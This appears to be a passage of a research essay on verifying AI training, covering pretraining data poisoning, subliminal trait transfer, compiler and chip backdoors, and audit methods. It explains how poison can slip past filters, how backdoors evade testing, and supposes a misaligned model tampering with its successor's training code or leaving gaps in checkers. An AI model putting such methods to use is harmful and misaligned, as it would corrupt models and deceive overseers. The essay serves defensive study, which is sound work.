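*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) extended these results to models that write computer commands. Its backdoors survived clean post-training in models with 1.7 and 4 billion weights, and worked better in larger models. Without the trigger, the poisoned models misbehaved in at most 0.06% of samples, and the 4-billion-weight model averaged 58.5% on benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model, so ordinary testing would have found nothing wrong. The poison made up 0.1% of the data, about 600 times the share in Souly's largest model, so the study shows that a harmful backdoor can survive clean post-training, but not that 250 documents would be enough to plant one.

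Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted a general preference for one company over a rival that needed no trigger. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, poisoning 0.001% of the tokens raised the preference from 52.5% to 63.7%. After ordinary fine-tuning, only 2.3 percentage points of that difference remained, and larger models generally kept less of the effect.

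The two studies therefore suggest opposite effects of model size. One possible reason is that a general preference can appear in any conversation, so fine-tuning may change it, while a triggered behaviour does not appear during clean training. If that is right, post-training is least effective against the backdoors that are hardest to find by testing.

A developer might still hope to notice poisoning because it makes the model worse overall. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much perplexity on clean text rises with the share of poison, ε. The relative increase was roughly

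Δ ≈ C·ε^a

where C and a depend on the model and on how long it has trained. They prove that a would normally equal 2 if training were mathematically smooth, so a thousandth of the poison would do a millionth of the damage. Real models gave exponents that weren't whole numbers. But even if a were only 1, and 1% poison raised perplexity by 10%, the 0.00016% in Souly's largest model would raise it by 0.0016%. Nobody would notice that.

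### What a filter can do

Developers already filter their data, so most poisoned documents may never reach the model. If each document gets through with probability p and the attacker needs n of them, the attacker has to place about n/p. With n at 250 and a dataset of ten billion documents, this gives:

| Share of poison the filters remove | Documents the attacker must place | Share of ten billion |
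|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 0.0000025% |
| 99% | 25,000 | 0.00025% |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 0.0025% |
| 99.99% | 2.5 million | 0.025% |

A filter that catches 99% of the poison sounds excellent, but an attacker with a program for posting text could probably manage 25,000 documents.

The calculation makes the large assumptions that 250 documents are enough for whatever behaviour the attacker wants and that each document has the same random chance of passing the filter. Real filters react to features of the text, so similar documents tend to pass or fail together. An attacker who can run the filter privately can discard the documents that fail before submitting any, and so again needs only 250.

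The calculation also assumes that nobody looks at the documents the filter rejects. In the second row, it would have rejected 24,750 documents that share something, perhaps an odd phrase. Those would be much easier to spot than the 250 that got through, so developers should keep the rejected documents and search them for patterns.

Graf and colleagues estimated how often poison posted in comments on public websites would reach the training data. Of 181,857 pages in a large web archive, 3.4% had comment sections. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments that the researchers inserted into stored copies of such pages, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the filters. Multiplying these rates gives a success rate of about 0.13%, so getting 250 poisoned pages through would take roughly 190,000 attempts. The filters were removing pages that looked low in quality rather than responding to the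 poison, since pages with their ordinary comments passed only slightly more often, at 7.2%.

These estimates cover one openly published set of filters, and real websites may block automated comments. The inserted comments averaged about 38 words, while Souly's poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 pages with such a comment are probably a weaker dose than 250 of Souly's documents.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed the signal from gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims. Rewriting therefore helps more against the kind of attack that Souly and colleagues studied than against plausible lies.

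### Traits that pass through unrelated text

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's writing even though the writing has nothing to do with the trait. Filters and human readers look for harmful content, so they can miss data that passes on a harmful trait this way.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They delete any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, then fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on about 10,000 of the remaining lists. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often names the cat.

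Later work suggests that the effect isn't limited to harmless preferences. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained students on numbers from a teacher that tended to cheat at a game by hacking. The students attempted to hack in 58.3% of episodes. A backdoor also passed from teacher to student, even though the numbers contained neither the names nor the French text involved in the backdoor.

Developers train on more and more text that other models wrote. If one of those models has a hidden loyalty, its successor might inherit that loyalty by training on worked arithmetic problems the older model wrote, and a reviewer who read every line would find only arithmetic. A faithful training transcript would record those problems without revealing the loyalty.

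Researchers disagree about when the effect occurs. Nief and colleagues found it fragile. With LoRA fine-tuning, a student's preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when its standing instructions were the same in training and testing, but only to about 13% when the instructions were removed for the test. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that teacher and student must start from the same weights, and that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal. By contrast, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer without LoRA, and between models that differ in starting weights, training text, size or architecture.

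If the first two are right, a developer can get much of the protection it needs by paraphrasing model-written text or taking it from an unrelated model. If the third is right, using an unrelated model may not protect the new one. Until this is resolved, it is safer to treat any model that writes training data as part of the new model's ancestry. Jia and colleagues required a separate proof for any existing model that a run started from, and a model that supplies the data needs one for the same reason.

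Testing the student is possible but difficult. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that related traits also pass from teacher to student, sometimes more strongly than the teacher's own trait, so a test for the expected trait can miss the effect. But *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies an acquired trait from LoRA's changes to the student's weights, without seeing the data, and cites work by Hu and colleagues that recovered a teacher's trait from the data alone. A simple preference is probably much easier to recover this way than a loyalty that appears only in rare situations.

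Knowing the target doesn't always help the defender either. Souly and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Bouaziz and colleagues in which a model learned secret responses to certain prompts, although neither the prompts nor the responses appeared in its training text.

### What an outsider can check about the data

Even so, an outsider can check much of the data's origin and later handling. The easiest fault to catch is substitution. Some datasets list web addresses instead of storing the content, so anyone who buys an expired domain can change what later users download. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, reports that an attacker could poison 0.01% of the image dataset LAION-400M in this way for about $60. Publishing a hash of the content next to each address would expose the swap. It would also reject pages with harmless edits, such as a corrected spelling mistake,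 so storing a full copy is better where that is legal and affordable. Neither method helps if the content was already malicious when the dataset was compiled.

A source record gives a document's address, its collection date and, ideally, who could write on the page. A verifier can draw documents at random and look them up in a public archive. This could work well for ordinary web text, because Common Crawl, the archive Graf and colleagues sampled, supplies 97% of the documents available for the open dataset they studied. It works less well for licensed books or contractors' answers, which have no public copy. For model-written text, the record should include the hash of the weights that produced it.

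Graf and colleagues suggest using such records in the filtering itself. A developer could treat comments separately from the main text, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and compare snapshots of the same page to find recent additions.

If the developer logs the hashes of each cleaning step's input and output files, a verifier can check any step by rerunning it. Every document in the final dataset should trace back to the raw files. Any that doesn't must have been added after the filtering, perhaps by an insider. The logs can't show whether the filter was any good.

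To measure how often a data filter misses bad samples, a verifier can plant known bad samples in the raw data without telling the people who run the filter. If the verifier plants 300 and the filter catches them all, its miss rate for that kind of sample is below 1% with about 95% confidence. The verifier then removes any that the filter missed before training. This test takes few resources and would expose an insider who had quietly weakened the filter. But it measures performance only on attacks the verifier thought of, so a filter that catches every planted sample could still miss a new method.

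A second filter helps if a different team builds it from different examples. If each filter misses 1% of the poison and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss 0.01%, as in the last row of the table, and the attacker needs 2.5 million documents. If the second filter catches only half of what the first misses, the attacker needs 50,000.

Two filters also allow a rough estimate of how much both have missed, by the method biologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose the first finds 80 poisoned documents, the second finds 60, and 48 are on both lists. The second caught 48 of the first one's 80, or 60%. If it catches 60% of all poisoned documents, there are 100 in total. Together the filters found 92, so about eight remain. But if both tend to find the same obvious cases, the true number is higher. Two filters built on the same language model would probably miss many of the same documents,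 and neither would flag a poisoned list of numbers.

### Tracing a behaviour back to documents

After someone discovers bad behaviour, an investigator can try to work out which documents caused it. Exact replay is more useful for this than for discovering the behaviour. Open-1B has about 810 published checkpoints, one for every 100 steps. If a backdoor persisted once it appeared, an investigator could find the first affected checkpoint with a binary search of about ten tests. The 100 steps before that checkpoint cover roughly 500 million tokens, or 0.12% of the training text.

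The investigator could then replace suspicious documents from those steps with harmless ones of the same length and rerun the steps, which takes one H100 about a day. Because the replay is otherwise exact, any difference in behaviour must come from the replacements, whereas with approximate replay it could also come from rounding noise.

This wouldn't find all the poisoned documents directly. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the backdoor usually began to work only after the model had seen 100 or more of them, so most would come earlier in the run. But the few in the final stretch would show what the others looked like, and a text search might find the rest. Subliminal learning is a harder case, because the trait comes from thousands of examples that each contribute a little and have no phrase to search for.

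### Is it enough that anyone can search the data later?

Open-1B's full dataset is public. Supporters of this kind of openness can reply that nobody has to prove the data clean on the day of release, because an exact record lets anyone look for problems at any time. This reply deserves to be taken seriously because, as Anthropic points out, the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first, and the defender can then examine both the data and the finished model. The defender can also use detection methods that didn't exist when the attacker chose the documents.

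Reading a document takes a model about a third of the computation of training on it, so a reviewing model one-tenth the size of the trained one could search the whole dataset with about 3% of the computation used for training. Investigators could repeat the search whenever a better reviewing model became available.

But publication also helps attackers. Graf and colleagues point out that open projects reveal their sources and filtering tools, which an attacker could use to design text that passes the filters next time. And a search that succeeds two years after release cannot undo the harm done in the meantime.

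A private record could keep most of the benefit. The developer would publish a hash of the dataset, store the data where nobody can alter it, and open it to auditors when a question comes up. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note, recommends tracking all training data in a tamper-proof way so that companies can filter it before training or use it in audits afterwards. It also suggests limiting who knows about the filters, and accepting data that models generate midway through training only if the company has tracked and vetted its origin. In January 2026 its author suspected that leading companies did none of this tracking and relied on audits of the finished model.

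The claim that poison can be found by searching the record later therefore holds for poison that someone can recognise in the text, provided that an investigator eventually learns what to look for. Without the record, the investigator would have nothing to search. But a searchable record is no evidence that the data is clean, and it may never help to find traits that pass through unrelated text.

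Experiments could settle much of this. Forethought proposes contests in which one team poisons a model's training data and another tries to detect it, with the attackers gradually getting more access and knowledge of the defences. The most informative version would use a large model, a harmful and complex backdoor, and a developer's normal post-training. The defenders would get the complete data record but wouldn't know the target. Some of the models would be clean, so that the defenders couldn't win by flagging every model.

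If defenders detected the poison in all 60 of 60 such trials, with few false alarms, we could be about 95% confident that the true miss rate is below 5%. That would be a strong reason to accept a faithful run on a recorded and audited dataset. If attackers kept succeeding even when the defenders knew the target, inspecting the data's content would not be enough, and developers would have to restrict who and what can write the data.

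## Whether the compiler, the libraries and AI-written code can be checked

Even if all the training data were harmless, the software that processes it could corrupt the model. The chips run a compiler's translation of the training code, and that translation may contain things that the code does not.

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) explains that the compiler for the programming language C is itself written in C, so programmers use each version to build the next one. Information can therefore survive in the compiled program after it has disappeared from the source code.

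Thompson's harmless example is the vertical tab, a character that C programmers write as \v and computers store as the number 11. The first time, a programmer has to put the number 11 into the compiler's source code. Once that version has been compiled, the source can define \v as \v, because the compiled version already replaces \v with 11. The new source no longer contains the number 11, but every later compiler will still produce it.

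Malicious code can persist in the same way. Thompson described a compiler that added a secret password to the Unix login program and copied its malicious code into every new compiler it built, even though the source of both programs was clean. Recompiling everything from clean source would not remove the malicious code. *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023) published Thompson's original code and ran it.

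It isn't clear how long such a backdoor would last in practice, because the compiler has to recognise its own source code, which programmers keep changing. But *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (Malka, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) showed that an ordinary build tool that never reads source code can carry a backdoor into almost every program of a Linux system built from clean source. A check therefore has to cover every tool that processes the finished programs, not only the compiler.

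### Compiling the compiler twice

Hardly anyone can review the machine code of a large compiler by hand. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) develops a practical alternative from an idea Henry Spencer posted online in 1998.

Suppose you have downloaded a compiler as an executable file, A, along with the source code, S, that its makers say they compiled with an earlier copy of A. You also have an unrelated compiler, T, from someone else.

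1. Compile S with A. You should get A again, bit for bit. This confirms that you have the right settings, but a compiler with self-copying malicious code passes too.
2. Compile S with T, and call the result X. Its bits differ from A's because T translates code in its own way, but X should do the same job as an honest A, since both come from S.
3. Compile S with X, and call the result Y.
4. Compare Y with A, bit for bit.

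Wheeler explains why Y should match an honest A using the example of a program that prints the sum of 2 and 2. Two compilers will turn it into two different executables, but both will print 4. A compiler is also a program, and its output is another program. X and an honest A are two translations of the same compiler, so they must produce the same file when they compile S.

Suppose A is 1,000 kilobytes long and X is 1,400, because T produces bulkier code. If A contains no malicious code, Y is identical to A. If A instead contains 5 kilobytes of malicious code that copies itself into every new compiler, compiling S with A still gives A. But T doesn't contain this code, so X doesn't either, and Y is 995 kilobytes.

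If the makers built A with an older version of their compiler, you compile that version's source in step 2 and S in step 3.

Using an automatic theorem prover, Wheeler proved that if Y matches A and certain assumptions hold, A does exactly what S specifies. The main assumptions are:

- T has no malicious code that affects these two compilations. It can be slow, lack features or even be malicious in other ways. It can also be a secret compiler that nobody has released, which would make it very hard for an attacker to prepare for the test.
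- T supports everything that the source code uses, including any nonstandard features of the language.
- The compiler that S describes always gives the same output for the same input.
- The tools that fetch the files, run the steps and compare the results are honest.

A mismatch shows only that at least one assumption is false, and the cause may not be malicious. Wheeler found that organisations often couldn't rebuild their own programs exactly, because they hadn't recorded everything that went into the build. He still demonstrated the method on four compilers, including the large and widely used GCC and a small compiler that contained malicious code.

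You could avoid the test by always building the compiler with T, but then an attacker would only need to corrupt T. With double-compiling, the attacker has to corrupt both A and T.

One objection is that T and A may have the same fault. In an experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that programs written separately to the same specification tended to fail on the same inputs. Wheeler replies that they studied accidental errors, and that two unrelated makers are extremely unlikely to write the same self-copying malicious code by accident. The compilers also need to agree on only one input, the source code being checked. This answer works well for compilers but less well for training code, which processes billions of different inputs and can easily contain accidental errors.

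A match also doesn't show that S is harmless. Someone still has to read it, although that is much easier than reading machine code.

### Reproducible builds and the first compiler

Most people download software that a build server has compiled, and an attacker who controls the server can change the files. A build is reproducible if anyone who starts from the same source code and tools gets the same file, bit for bit. Outsiders can then rebuild a release and compare their file with the published one. If someone has tampered with the build server, as in the attack on LiteLLM, the two files should differ. Hatta notes that the Linux distributions Debian, Tails and NixOS have invested heavily in reproducible builds.

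If everyone who rebuilds the software uses the same corrupted compiler, they will all get the same corrupted file, so a hundred matching builds are no better evidence than one. Double-compiling is one remedy. Another is to make the software bootstrappable, which means building everything from a starting set of programs small enough for people to inspect.

The starting set for NixOS contains about twenty ready-made programs, including a C compiler, according to Malka and colleagues. That is far too much machine code to check by hand. Guix, another distribution, starts its chain of compilers from a 357-byte program, which a person can check byte by byte, and uses it to build steadily more capable tools. It still needs some larger ready-made software to run the process. A compiler built this way would also be a good choice for T.

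AI developers could use all of this for the ordinary programs in their training systems. It works less well for the libraries and compilers that chip makers distribute without source code, which an outsider would need to run the test. The chip maker would have to run the test itself or open its source code to an auditor.

### Compilers for neural networks

Before a company puts a trained model into use, it often runs the model through a specialised compiler, which turns the network into fast machine code for a particular chip. Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *ImpNet*, mapped the process from raw data to running model. Their map has 24 places where an attacker could insert a backdoor and 24 points where a defender could look for one. They showed that a malicious compiler can add a backdoor without touching the weights, which hides it from most of those points:

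| Where the defender looks | Whether a backdoor added by the compiler is visible |
|---|---|
| Training data | No, because it doesn't exist yet |
| Architecture, training settings and weights | No, because the compiler doesn't change them |
| Source code of the compiler | Only if the attacker changed the source, and then probably only to someone who reads it line by line |
| Intermediate versions of the model inside the compiler | In principle, in versions that come after the change, if the compiler reports them honestly |
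| Finished machine code | It is there, but very hard to recognise |
| Answers to test questions | Almost never, because the questions won't contain the trigger |

In one compiled language model, the backdoor added about 600 lines to a 12,000-line function. Clifford and colleagues consider such code practically impossible to find unless the defender knows exactly what kind of attack to expect. The text trigger didn't appear in Wikipedia, so ordinary test questions would be very unlikely to set it off.

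A model with this kind of backdoor would pass an exact replay of its training, and the hash of its weights would be correct. A scanner that examines the weights would also find nothing.

The map leaves out the compilers that developers use during training. A malicious change to one of these compilers would affect the gradients and end up in the weights. Replay could detect it, but only if the auditor's compiler didn't contain the same change.

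Honest compilers can also change what a model does. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, found that unmodified compilers slightly changed models' outputs, and that for 31 of 100 popular models there were inputs on which compiling changed the prediction. The cause is rounding. For example, a compiler may simplify

(0.1·x + 0.3) − 0.1

to

0.1·x + 0.2

The original formula and the simplified one are equal in ordinary algebra, but if a chip keeps three significant digits and x is 1,000, the original gives 99.9 and the simplified one gives 100. When a model's two highest scores are almost tied, a difference like this can change which is higher. Developers should test the compiled model, since tests on the original model may not apply to it.

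### Proofs and comparisons between compilers

A developer can try to prove that compiled code does what its source code specifies. One way is to prove the compiler correct, as the makers of the C compiler CompCert did. Another is translation validation, in which a separate program tries to prove, after each compilation, that the compiled code computes the same thing as the source for every possible input. This works even if the compiler is malicious, because a hidden trigger changes the result for at least one input, and the proof should then fail however rare that input is. Ordinary testing tries only some inputs, so it can't guarantee finding the trigger.

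Rounding makes translation validation harder for neural networks. A validator that uses ordinary algebra would accept the simplification above, even though it might change the model's predictions. If the validator requires identical bits, it has to reject many of the shortcuts that make compiled models fast. The lost speed may be acceptable for a model that must be exactly reproducible, because its makers have already given up some speed to control the rounding.

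The validator and the tools behind CompCert's proofs are also software. Clifford and colleagues call this a potential bootstrap problem, since the tools may have to validate themselves. They also cite research showing that even a correct optimisation can break a program's security guarantees.

A simpler check is to compile the model with two compilers from different makers and compare the answers. A backdoor usually changes the answer completely. In tests of three compilers on small image classifiers, Chen and colleagues found that compiling changed the output scores by less than a millionth, so the comparison needs only a very small tolerance.

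The comparison reveals a backdoor only on inputs that contain the trigger, so the operator has to keep running it while the model is in use. Running every request through both versions would double the computation. Comparing a random 1% of requests instead would give the operator a 1% chance of catching a backdoor that someone used once, and about a 95% chance of catching one that they used 300 times.

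Clifford and colleagues advise against splitting the model's layers among several compilers because a single malicious compiler could be enough to corrupt the whole model. If the operator instead compares complete versions from two compilers, the attacker has to corrupt both compilers in the same way. For safety-critical models, they recommend rejecting precompiled models and proprietary compilers that nobody can verify, even if this makes the models slower.

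### The library on both sides of a replay

Exact replay of training has a similar weakness. The software that audits Open-1B uses RepOps, the same library used to train the model. Suppose RepOps had a fault that changed the gradients whenever a certain phrase appeared in the training text. The fault would affect the original run and the replay in the same way, so the hashes would match.

A match shows that RepOps produces these weights from the declared data, but not that RepOps does the mathematics correctly. *OPEN-1B* claims that its audit "guarantees that the model was trained exactly as declared", which is true only if everyone accepts RepOps as part of the declaration. The audit still depends on the prover's software by the standard Rivest and Wack proposed for voting machines, because an undetected change in RepOps could cause an undetectable change in the weights.

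Gensyn released the full training code but calls the RepOps library "proprietary", so outsiders may be able to run it without seeing all of its source code.

Replaying the training on different kinds of hardware gives some protection. RepOps has separate arithmetic code for ordinary processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs, and a different compiler translates each version. If NVIDIA's compiler had inserted something during training, a replay on an Apple computer would probably give different bits. An auditor who wants to test the compilers should avoid the type of chip that Gensyn used. This doesn't help if Gensyn's programmers made the same mistake in every version, or if the fault is in code that all the versions share, such as the code that selects the documents.

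To find faults like these, someone else would have to write a second program that repeats the training steps without using RepOps. It would need a published specification of every rounding, including:

- every convention that RepOps imposes on the chips, and the order in which the cluster combines its gradients
- the exact method for calculating exponentials and similar functions, because the usual standard for floating-point arithmetic doesn't require identical last digits
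- how to convert numbers to 8 bits and back
- the formulas that generate random numbers and put the data in order

Even a small detail like the choice of hash function matters. Gensyn's data order depends partly on SHA-256 hashes of the data sources' names. A programmer who used Python's built-in hash function instead could get a different order every time the program started.

*OPEN-1B* explains several of these rules, but calls its account of the numerical problems a short summary. It isn't clear whether a complete specification or an independent second program exists. Anyone who writes a second program can test it against the hashes Gensyn published for every step. One wrong rounding would probably cause a mismatch almost immediately. The programmer would then have to find out whether the mistake was in the new program, the specification or RepOps.

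Gensyn's comparison run in PyTorch can't fill this role. It used independent code and the same data, but a different number format, so its results couldn't match the RepOps run's bit for bit. Comparing the two loss curves might reveal a large error in RepOps, but not a few altered steps.

The second program could be slow, like Wheeler's unrelated compiler. A typical step of Open-1B takes about 5 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations, judging by Gensyn's figures. A simple program doing 100 billion operations a second would need about six days for one step, so 300 such machines could check 300 random steps in a week. A regulator could afford that, though it would be expensive for a volunteer. If the second program found no fault in a large sample of steps, auditors could use RepOps for the rest with much more confidence.

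### Code that AI models write

AI models now write much of the code at the companies that build them. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. This self-reported figure doesn't show how much of that code affects training or how carefully people reviewed it.

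Thompson described a loop in which one version of a compiler builds the next. The same loop can occur with AI models, because a model can now write part of the code that trains its successor. Banerjee and Aarne worry that a misaligned model might tamper with its successor this way. Hatta argues that licences couldn't restrain a system that rewrites its own training code, data selection and evaluation software. He proposes requiring "recursive verifiability" for such systems.

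Unlike Thompson's malicious code, which didn't appear in any source file, the code a model writes is source code that people can read. If the developer commits to every version of it, investigators can go back to it years later. But a model can write code much faster than people can review it, and a developer may ask the same model to do the reviewing. Double-compiling won't catch malicious source code, because even a compiler that hasn't been tampered with will translate it faithfully.

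A model that writes both the training code and the program that checks it can make the same mistake in both, even by accident. Suppose a batch contains a 10-word document with a loss of 4 per word and a 90-word document with a loss of 2 per word. The specification calls for the average over all words, which is 2.2. The model might mistakenly average each document first and then average the two results, which gives 3 and puts far too much weight on the short document. If it also writes the test, it may well list 3 as the correct answer, and the faulty code will pass.

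Shared misunderstandings like this can badly weaken a check that looks strong. Suppose the code contains 1,000 faults and an independent checker would miss 5% of them, or 50. If the checker shares the misunderstanding behind half of the faults, it misses those 500 and 5% of the rest, or 525 in total. A deceptive model could do more harm by deliberately leaving a gap in the checker to match the malicious code.

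Formal proofs reduce how much AI-written code people have to trust. A person could write a short, slow version of a training step and ask a model for a fast version and a proof that both versions give the same bits for every input. A small proof checker, written by someone else, then checks each step of the proof. Reviewers have to read the short version and the statement being proved, but not the fast code. If the model had hidden a trigger in the fast code, no valid proof would exist.

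The short version could still be wrong. If it averages the documents incorrectly, the fast version can be proven to match it and still contain the same error. Wheeler makes a similar distinction about his own proofs. A program can confirm that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but people have to judge whether the assumptions describe the real world.

Nobody is likely to prove that all 392 million lines in the software stack Cesarano and Monperrus examined are correct. Developers should probably start with the parts that every other check depends on, such as the arithmetic of a training step, the hashing and the final comparison.

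For the rest, using tools from different makers is a more realistic defence. One company's model could write the training code, and another company's model could write the checker from the specification alone. To hide malicious code, someone would then have to corrupt both models, or the models would have to cooperate.

The gain against accidental errors is probably smaller. AI companies train their models on much of the same text, so the models may share misunderstandings, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did. A developer can measure this overlap by planting known faults in the code and counting how many both checkers miss.

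AI may also make writing an independent second program much less work. Hatta describes how, in 2026, the maintainer of chardet, a Python library that detects a text file's encoding, used an AI agent to rewrite it in about five working days. An analysis found that the new version had less than 1.3% structural overlap with earlier ones. Matching RepOps bit for bit would probably be much harder, but an AI agent could test its work automatically against the published hashes.

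Low overlap doesn't guarantee independence, though. The maintainer had worked with the old chardet code for over a decade, and an agent that reads an existing program can repeat that program's errors in completely different code. An agent writing a second RepOps as a check should therefore get the specification and the hashes, but not the original code.

All these programs, including the proof checker, still run on chips. Thompson warned that malicious code becomes harder to find at lower levels of a computer, and that in a processor's built-in microcode it would be "almost impossible to detect".

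## Whether the chips have to be trusted

A chip can return a wrong result without reporting an error, and the program then continues with the wrong number. Engineers call this silent data corruption. Most cases are accidents, so an auditor needs to know how often they happen before treating a mismatch as evidence of cheating. Error-correcting codes protect numbers held in memory. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) point out in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that these codes can't catch a mistake made during a calculation.

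### How often chips get it wrong

*Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates from Google's data-centre records that about 1,000 chips in every million silently corrupt data because of defects that factory tests missed. The figure ranged from 318 to 1,857 across 11 platforms, and newer platforms were not clearly better. Among AI chips known to be defective, the median rate was one wrong output per chip every six and a half weeks of checked training (916,000 per billion hours).

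At those rates, a cluster of 16,000 chips would contain about 16 bad ones and produce about 19 wrong results in 54 days. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta blamed silent corruption for six interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 on roughly that many GPUs. Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini. The comparison is rough, because the chips differ and operators remove bad ones they find, but it suggests that many errors never interrupt a run.

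Testing finds only some of these chips in advance. On one large Google platform, a few days of tests before use caught 12% of the defective machines that Google eventually found. Google sends fewer than a tenth of its defective chips back to their makers, choosing the ones that seem most worth studying. The makers found nothing wrong with 36% of the chips they received.

### What the errors do to a model

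Ma and colleagues took 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests for silent corruption and paired each with a healthy one. The healthy machines all produced bit-identical results, so any difference within a pair came from the fault. During pretraining, the faulty and healthy machines had almost identical loss, but their weights drifted steadily apart. One faulty machine matched its partner for 450 steps before it began to drift.

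Most models fine-tuned on faulty machines were about as accurate as those fine-tuned on healthy ones. But on one faulty machine, the loss jumped near the end of fine-tuning, and the resulting model had 0% accuracy on a reading test, compared with 91% for the model from the healthy machine.

A developer who watches only the loss can miss corrupted weights. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped bits during matrix multiplications in small language models and found that the weights changed even when the loss did not. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that the most lasting damage came from faults in the part of the model that determines which earlier words matter, though those faults barely changed the loss when they happened.

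Real faults may do different damage from the ones researchers inject. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped one bit at a time, but *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in the circuits of a modern GPU and found that single-bit flips were a minority of the errors.

### Catching an accident by recomputing

A checksum can catch a wrong result with little extra computation. Suppose a chip multiplies 2 and 3 each by 4 and gets 8 and 12. The total, 20, should equal (2 + 3) × 4. If the chip returns 13 instead of 12, the totals disagree. But in floating-point arithmetic, rounding makes the totals differ slightly even on a working chip, so the check needs a tolerance, and it misses faults whose errors fall within that tolerance.

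*Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) set a target of catching 90% of flipped bits in the exponent, the part of a floating-point number that determines its size. The checksum caught 304 of 400, or 76%. Ma and colleagues also found that checksums did not reliably detect errors on the faulty machines they borrowed, and concluded that recomputation may be the best method. They suggest using a spare machine to repeat one machine's work at each step, switching to a different machine each time, and compare the gradients.

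The system in *TrainSDC* repeats, on the same chip, only the calculations where faults are hardest to notice, and compares short fingerprints of the two results. Together with its other protections, this made training 1.65% to 6.76% slower. The system assumes that a temporary fault won't affect both calculations the same way. But a permanent defect might do so, and a deliberate change to the chip certainly could, so an auditor should repeat the calculations on a different chip.

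The comparison also has to be exact. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that Meta trains tens of models on both AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, with training losses that agree to within 0.3%. This is good evidence against large errors, but the faulty machines in the pretraining experiment would probably have passed this test, because their losses were almost the same as those of the healthy machines.

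Inspectors still can't tell from an exact mismatch whether someone caused it. One of the 15 machines rarely made mistakes when the researchers paused it to check each part of the calculation, but it made them at every step when they checked less often and it worked harder. An honest developer may therefore be unable to reproduce a fault. Inspectors should probably take the chip immediately and test it under heavy load, but a clever attacker could make tampering look like an ordinary defect.

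### What inspectors can find

Researchers have described malicious circuits in AI chips that could restore a backdoor already removed from a model. Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025) note in *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* that software-level analysis can't detect such circuits. The remaining options are testing the chip, taking it apart, or tracking where it has been.

Many ordinary defects pass the tests, even though nobody designed them to escape detection. A deliberate change could be designed to take effect only in response to one particular 64-bit pattern. Trying every such pattern at a billion a second would take about 585 years, but Mitra and colleagues say that makers often consider more than several minutes of testing per chip impractical.

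Inspectors can instead open a chip and compare its circuits with the design, if the maker will disclose the design. This usually destroys the chip. If an attacker altered 100 chips out of 100,000, inspectors would have to open about 3,000 for a 95% chance of finding an altered one. If the maker altered all of them, opening one would be enough if the change is visible.

Inspecting a chip may not reveal tampering. In the forum version of his draft, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, Cankaya describes an attack that alters only the dopants, the impurities that control how a transistor behaves. It adds no circuits and leaves the layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal it. A commenter replied that analysing the chip's random numbers would expose this particular attack, but accepted the wider point about attackers' creativity.

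The reply is right only if the tampering makes the numbers look less random. A chip could encrypt the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with a good cipher, and the output would pass any practical statistical test. Anyone who knew the cipher's key could still predict every number. Cankaya also cites a review that found, after three decades of work on electronics for nuclear inspections, "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

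A chip register can show that the chip in a rack is the one that left the factory, which helps to catch a later swap, but it can't reveal that a chip was altered in the factory. Tracking is more useful if buyers pick their chips at random after manufacture. An attacker targeting one data centre then has to alter a large share of the chips, which makes inspectors more likely to open an altered one.

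### Can two distrusted chips replace a trusted one?

Many people who work on attestation would say that some trusted chip is unavoidable. Attestation depends on the chip maker's keys, and even the laptop that checks the signature contains a chip. The scheme that Harack and colleagues describe also depends on a data centre that both sides have vetted.

Cankaya recommends that researchers largely stop trying to build processors that two rival states can both trust. In his auditing room, each side relies on its own cluster, and the two clusters' results have to match. Both sides need to examine only simple optical parts, which contain no logic for an attacker to corrupt.

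This removes the need for a chip that both sides trust, but each side still has to trust its own. That is reasonable to ask of the United States or China. A country that makes no advanced chips would have to use, say, one American and one Chinese machine, and assume that the two suppliers wouldn't collude to produce the same wrong answer.

Settling a dispute over a training run may not require a trusted chip. The procedure that Arun and colleagues designed narrows the dispute to one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. If the two sides also compared the running totals inside that operation, they could narrow it to a single multiplication or addition, which a person could check by hand. The remaining danger is that two machines produce the same wrong answer, because then nobody starts a dispute.

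### Four kinds of hardware, one training step

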